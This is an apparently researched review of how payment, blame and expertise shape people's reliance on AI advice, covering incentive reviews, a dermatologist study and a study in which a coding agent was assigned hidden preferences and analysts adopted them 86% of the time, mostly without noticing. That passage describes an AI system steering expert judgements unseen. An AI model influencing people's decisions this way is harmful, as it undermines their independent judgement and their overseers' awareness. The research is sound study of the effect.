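The payments are tiny compared with the harm a wrong decision can do, but most of that harm falls on people other than the decision-maker. A doctor who misses a tumour still receives the same salary that month. An online worker who earns 27 cents per correct prediction may have more money at stake in each case than a salaried probation officer. The officer is careful because she cares about the people affected, or because others may blame her if she gets it wrong, and it is not obvious that a 27-cent payment has the same effect as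 either motive.

Experiments also tend to leave out workload. Consider a doctor who has an hour to read 20 scans, and who needs one minute to accept the AI's reading or five minutes to do her own. Accepting all 20 would take 20 minutes, and the other 40 minutes allow her to read ten of the scans herself. Paying her for accuracy can't raise that number, though she may choose the ten more carefully. Participants who can take as long as they like are able to respond to higher pay by checking more, so experiments may overstate what pay would do in a busy clinic. (Holstein and colleagues' five-minute limit was an exception.)

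### Blame and liability

Accuracy pay usually treats all mistakes alike, but at work people may judge a mistake by how it came about. Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI on a yes-or-no diagnosis, so that exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is *q*. Following wrong advice would cost her *F* in blame, and overriding correct advice would cost her *O*. She expects to lose (1 − *q*)*F* by following the AI and *qO* by overriding it. If she only wants to avoid blame, she should follow it when

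*q* > *F*/(*F* + *O*)

If overriding a correct AI and following a wrong one are equally bad, a clinician should follow the AI's advice when she is at least 50% sure it is right. If her hospital treats overriding a correct AI as three times as bad, that threshold falls to 25%, and she should sometimes follow advice she thinks is probably wrong. If the hospital treats following a wrong AI as three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%.

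Doubling both *F* and *O* does not change the threshold, so raising the reward for a right answer from 20 cents to $2 does not bring an experiment any closer to the situation in either hospital. To imitate those situations, a researcher would have to pay differently for the two kinds of mistake, as an independence bonus crudely does.

The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* describes an essay warning of a "responsibility gap", in which no human is clearly responsible when an AI system's errors cause harm. Such a gap would make *F* small in the formula, so people would have reason to follow almost any advice.

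Almog's remote workers seem to have felt the opposite pressure, since they followed the AI less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Their possible contract extension was much closer to a career stake than a few cents are. A real stake can evidently make reliance worse if people think their employer values independence more than accuracy.

### How researchers choose the amount

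*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews how researchers pay participants in studies of decisions made with AI. It includes 97 studies that used online crowd workers. The literature search ended in November 2023, so the review provides little information about experiments with recent chatbots.

Of the 97 studies, 88 described at least part of a payment scheme. Forty-seven offered both base pay and a bonus, and five mentioned only a bonus. Kaur and colleagues count 41 with base pay alone, but their other figures imply 36. On either count, participants' pay apparently didn't depend on their answers in at least two fifths of the 88 studies.

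The payments were small. One study paid $1 for taking part and up to $1 more for accurate forecasts. Another paid everyone a flat $2.50, and a third gave relatively large bonuses to the two participants who made the most virtual money. Most researchers did not explain how they chose the amount, though a few cited the minimum wage or the recruitment platform's recommendations. Those are reasonable ways to set fair pay, but they are unrelated to how serious a mistake would be in the decision the experiment imitates.

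The size of the rewards and penalties can determine the result. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, the 10-cent rewards and penalties made it worth answering whenever participants were more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer had cost 30 cents, the threshold would have been 30/(10 + 30) = 75%. A participant who believed that the AI was right 70% of the time should copy its answer when the penalty is 10 cents and say "I don't know" when it is 30 cents. The experimenter would record a large difference in reliance even though her trust in the AI was the same.

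Kaur and colleagues also worry that money may replace the stakes in the story as a participant's main motive. A participant told that she is deciding on a patient's treatment may be thinking mainly about her bonus. Under their framework, researchers should decide what behaviour they want to encourage and fit the payment scheme to the aims of the study. They should then reflect on the scheme and document it, for which Kaur and colleagues offer a reporting template and a public repository. Better documentation would make it easier to find out why two experiments disagree, but it would not make a small bonus equivalent to a real consequence such as a lawsuit.

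### What higher pay usually does

Economists and psychologists were arguing about paying participants long before AI advice became common. Camerer and Hogarth's 1999 review, *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, covered 74 experiments that varied how much participants could earn. The most common result was no effect on average performance, although pay often made results less variable. Pay improved performance mainly in tasks where more effort produces better answers.

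Camerer and Hogarth compare a participant to a business that needs both capital and labour. Her capital is her knowledge and skill, and her labour is her effort. Money can increase effort immediately, but it can't provide years of training during a half-hour session. Many of the results on AI advice fit this well. In a maze-tracing task, which takes only patience, people caught more of the AI's mistakes when a right answer paid 50 cents. A prize made no meaningful difference when the task was to spot errors in a company's emissions figures, which can require accounting knowledge.

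Under the same framework, null results from laypeople may not apply to experts. A prize that had no effect on Beck and colleagues' workers might lead a trained accountant to check the figures properly, because she has the knowledge the workers lacked. But if she already checks everything out of habit, the prize will have no effect on her either.

The review is mostly about performance, which can stay the same while reliance changes. In Greiner and colleagues' experiment on Vienna apartments, performance pay clearly increased how much weight participants gave the advice but hardly improved their final estimates. So although pay usually leaves average performance unchanged, that is not a good reason to expect the same of reliance.

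### Can cents show what a career would do?

Researchers who defend small payments can point out that they sometimes change behavior. Ten cents per answer was enough to make people ask an AI for advice less often. If people weigh effort against reward for 50 cents, they presumably do so for larger amounts.

The model of accuracy pay supports this position more than one might expect. Leo's threshold for accepting an AI's answer was 0.60 + (π − λ)/*b*, where *b* is the reward for a right answer, π is his attachment to his own answer, and λ is the effort he saves by accepting the AI's. The difference π − λ is worth two cents.

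| Value of a right answer | Leo's threshold if π − λ stays at 2 cents | Leo's threshold if π − λ is always a fifth of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 80% | 80% |
| $1 | 62% | 80% |
| $10 | 60.2% | 80% |
| $1,000 | 60.002% | 80% |

In the middle column, raising the reward from ten cents to a dollar produces nine tenths of the change that any reward could produce. In that case, how people behave in a laboratory for a dollar would be a good guide to what Leo would do with his career at stake.

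If Leo's attachment to his own judgment grows in proportion to the stakes, raising the stakes has no effect, as the last column shows. Motives such as fear of blame, or the belief that a human should make grave decisions, may grow this way. That would fit the finding that students chose an algorithm less often when the consequences were serious. If the attachment grew faster than the stakes, a more important decision would make Leo less willing to accept the AI's answer.

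Critics of small payments also argue, reasonably, that a null result may only show that the payment was too small or too confusing. For example, participants in the re-arrest experiment did not respond to unequal rewards, but this is very weak evidence of how a judge would respond to a threat to her career.

How well a result carries over to real stakes probably depends on what motivated the participants. Reading a scan takes about the same work whether a bonus or a patient's life depends on it, so effort should matter less as the stakes rise, as long as the doctor has time. Responsibility grows with the stakes, and experiments that pay cents hardly measure it.

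### Doctors who mostly kept their own answers

Studying professionals solves part of the problem, because they bring their training and habits with them. Küper, Lodde and colleagues recruited 223 dermatologists, most of them through the German professional association, and did not pay them. The dermatologists had an average of about 15 years of experience. Each rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw an AI's rating and could then revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate but did not learn which of its ratings were right until the end.

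In 1,384 cases, the doctors' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, but they switched to the right answer in only 139 (10%). In another 569 cases, their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and they gave up their correct answer in 82 (14%). Their average accuracy rose by one percentage point, to about 65%. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right 79% of the time.

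These doctors plainly under-relied on the AI, but it is less clear whether they could recognise its mistakes. Küper and colleagues report that doctors moved slightly further toward correct advice than toward incorrect advice, and interpret this as some ability to tell the two apart. However, the switching rates suggest the opposite. The scoring may partly explain this, since it counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong. A doctor whose rating was barely correct could become wrong by moving a few points, while one who was confidently wrong had to move most of the way across the scale to become correct.

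Trust had a modest influence. Doctors who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its correct advice, but they also gave up more of their own correct answers. The paper states that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in how often doctors accepted correct advice. Its own test statistic implies about 6%:

13.9 ÷ (13.9 + 222) ≈ 0.059

The square root of 0.059 is 0.24, so the paper probably reports the correlation as if it were the share of variation explained.

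More experienced doctors trusted the AI less and relied on it less. Its advice still helped doctors with more than five years of experience about as much as it helped the others. They gained 1.1 points and the others gained 0.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The dermatologists were more attached to their own answers than the laypeople who classified works of art by period in an earlier study by Küper and Krämer. Küper and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because of their expertise and partly because medical decisions carry more risk. But no patient was at risk in this experiment. The doctors may have brought habits from the clinic, where a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy, but the experiment counted both mistakes equally.

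The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) quotes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which an AI performed better than two thirds of the radiologists, but giving radiologists access to its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They frequently overrode the AI when it was confident. This result comes from comparing radiologists' performance with and without AI, so we can't tell from it whether paying them for accuracy or showing them outcomes would have helped.

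Experts can still be swayed by outside information. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the listing prices shown to students and to estate agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience. The altered prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students', but the agents largely denied being influenced, while the students admitted it. The site also describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid, though six people are too few to generalize from.

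### When neither answer is wrong

Professionals can also follow an AI very closely. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (using statistics to estimate what effect something has) to analyse data with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that had subsidised an advice service for its members and had to decide whether to offer it to all farms or end it.

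The analysts faced four choices, each between two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per dollar of operating costs, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the agent's instructions.

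The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the study, adds that analysts who had already taken the opposite side switched in 60% of cases. The dermatologists switched in 11% of the cases where either they or the AI was right, but not both.

The order of events may explain much of this contrast. Every dermatologist gave an answer before seeing the AI's. In 77% of the analysts' decisions, however, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. The agent also gave arguments, which analysts could accept without admitting a mistake.

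A coin flip also determined whether the agent favoured expanding or ending the advice service. This had a smaller effect on the analysts' final recommendation, about 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the agent could still influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

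Many analysts did not seem to notice this influence, or at least did not mention it. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. In explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), neither research experience nor low trust in AI reliably protected people.

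None of this is over-reliance as most experiments define it, because there was no right answer, and so no accuracy to pay for. In Leo's formula, money matters only through *b*(*q* − *s*), the reward multiplied by the difference between the AI's accuracy and his own. If both options are equally defensible, that difference is zero and no reward has any effect, whether it is ten cents or a promotion. The choice then depends only on whether the effort saved by accepting outweighs the wish to decide for oneself. Outcome feedback would not help either. The cooperative might learn next year how much its farms produced, but an analyst still would not know whether she should have measured yield per hectare.

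Going along with the agent may even have been sensible for each analyst. In the same Chinese report, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. If the two sets of analysts were comparable, the agent improved the quality of their work far more than it harmed it.

The problem arises when many people rely on the same agent. KIberblick reports that when the agent had no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten analysts who all use it could reach the same conclusion and appear to confirm one another, although they would be repeating one set of choices. Individual bonuses for accuracy would not prevent this, because no analyst loses anything by contributing to it.

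An employer could instead reward analysts for showing which alternatives they considered. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) suggests instructing the agent to point out choices that a competent analyst might make differently and explain why. He wants to be able to defend each choice before he signs an analysis. But paying for written explanations could fail in the same way as Holstein and colleagues' independence bonus, because an analyst could ask the agent to write the explanations too.

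The agent in the trial had instructions to take sides, and the analysts were new to farming data. Nearly a third of them had two years or less of experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limitations are good reasons to doubt that the figure would be 86% elsewhere, but an effect this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

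### What workplace records add

Records of real use avoid the artificial stakes of an experiment. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes another study of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks.

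These figures suggest that people don't reserve AI for trivial work, even when their own projects depend on the result. But the figures can't show whether people relied on the AI too much, because delegating an important task to a system that does it better than you could is a good decision. They also can't show the effects of pay or feedback, because no one varied either.

The 70% figure may also overstate how independent people are. The analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial made every final decision, so someone counting in a similar way might treat many of those decisions as the analysts' own, even though a coin flip had largely determined them.
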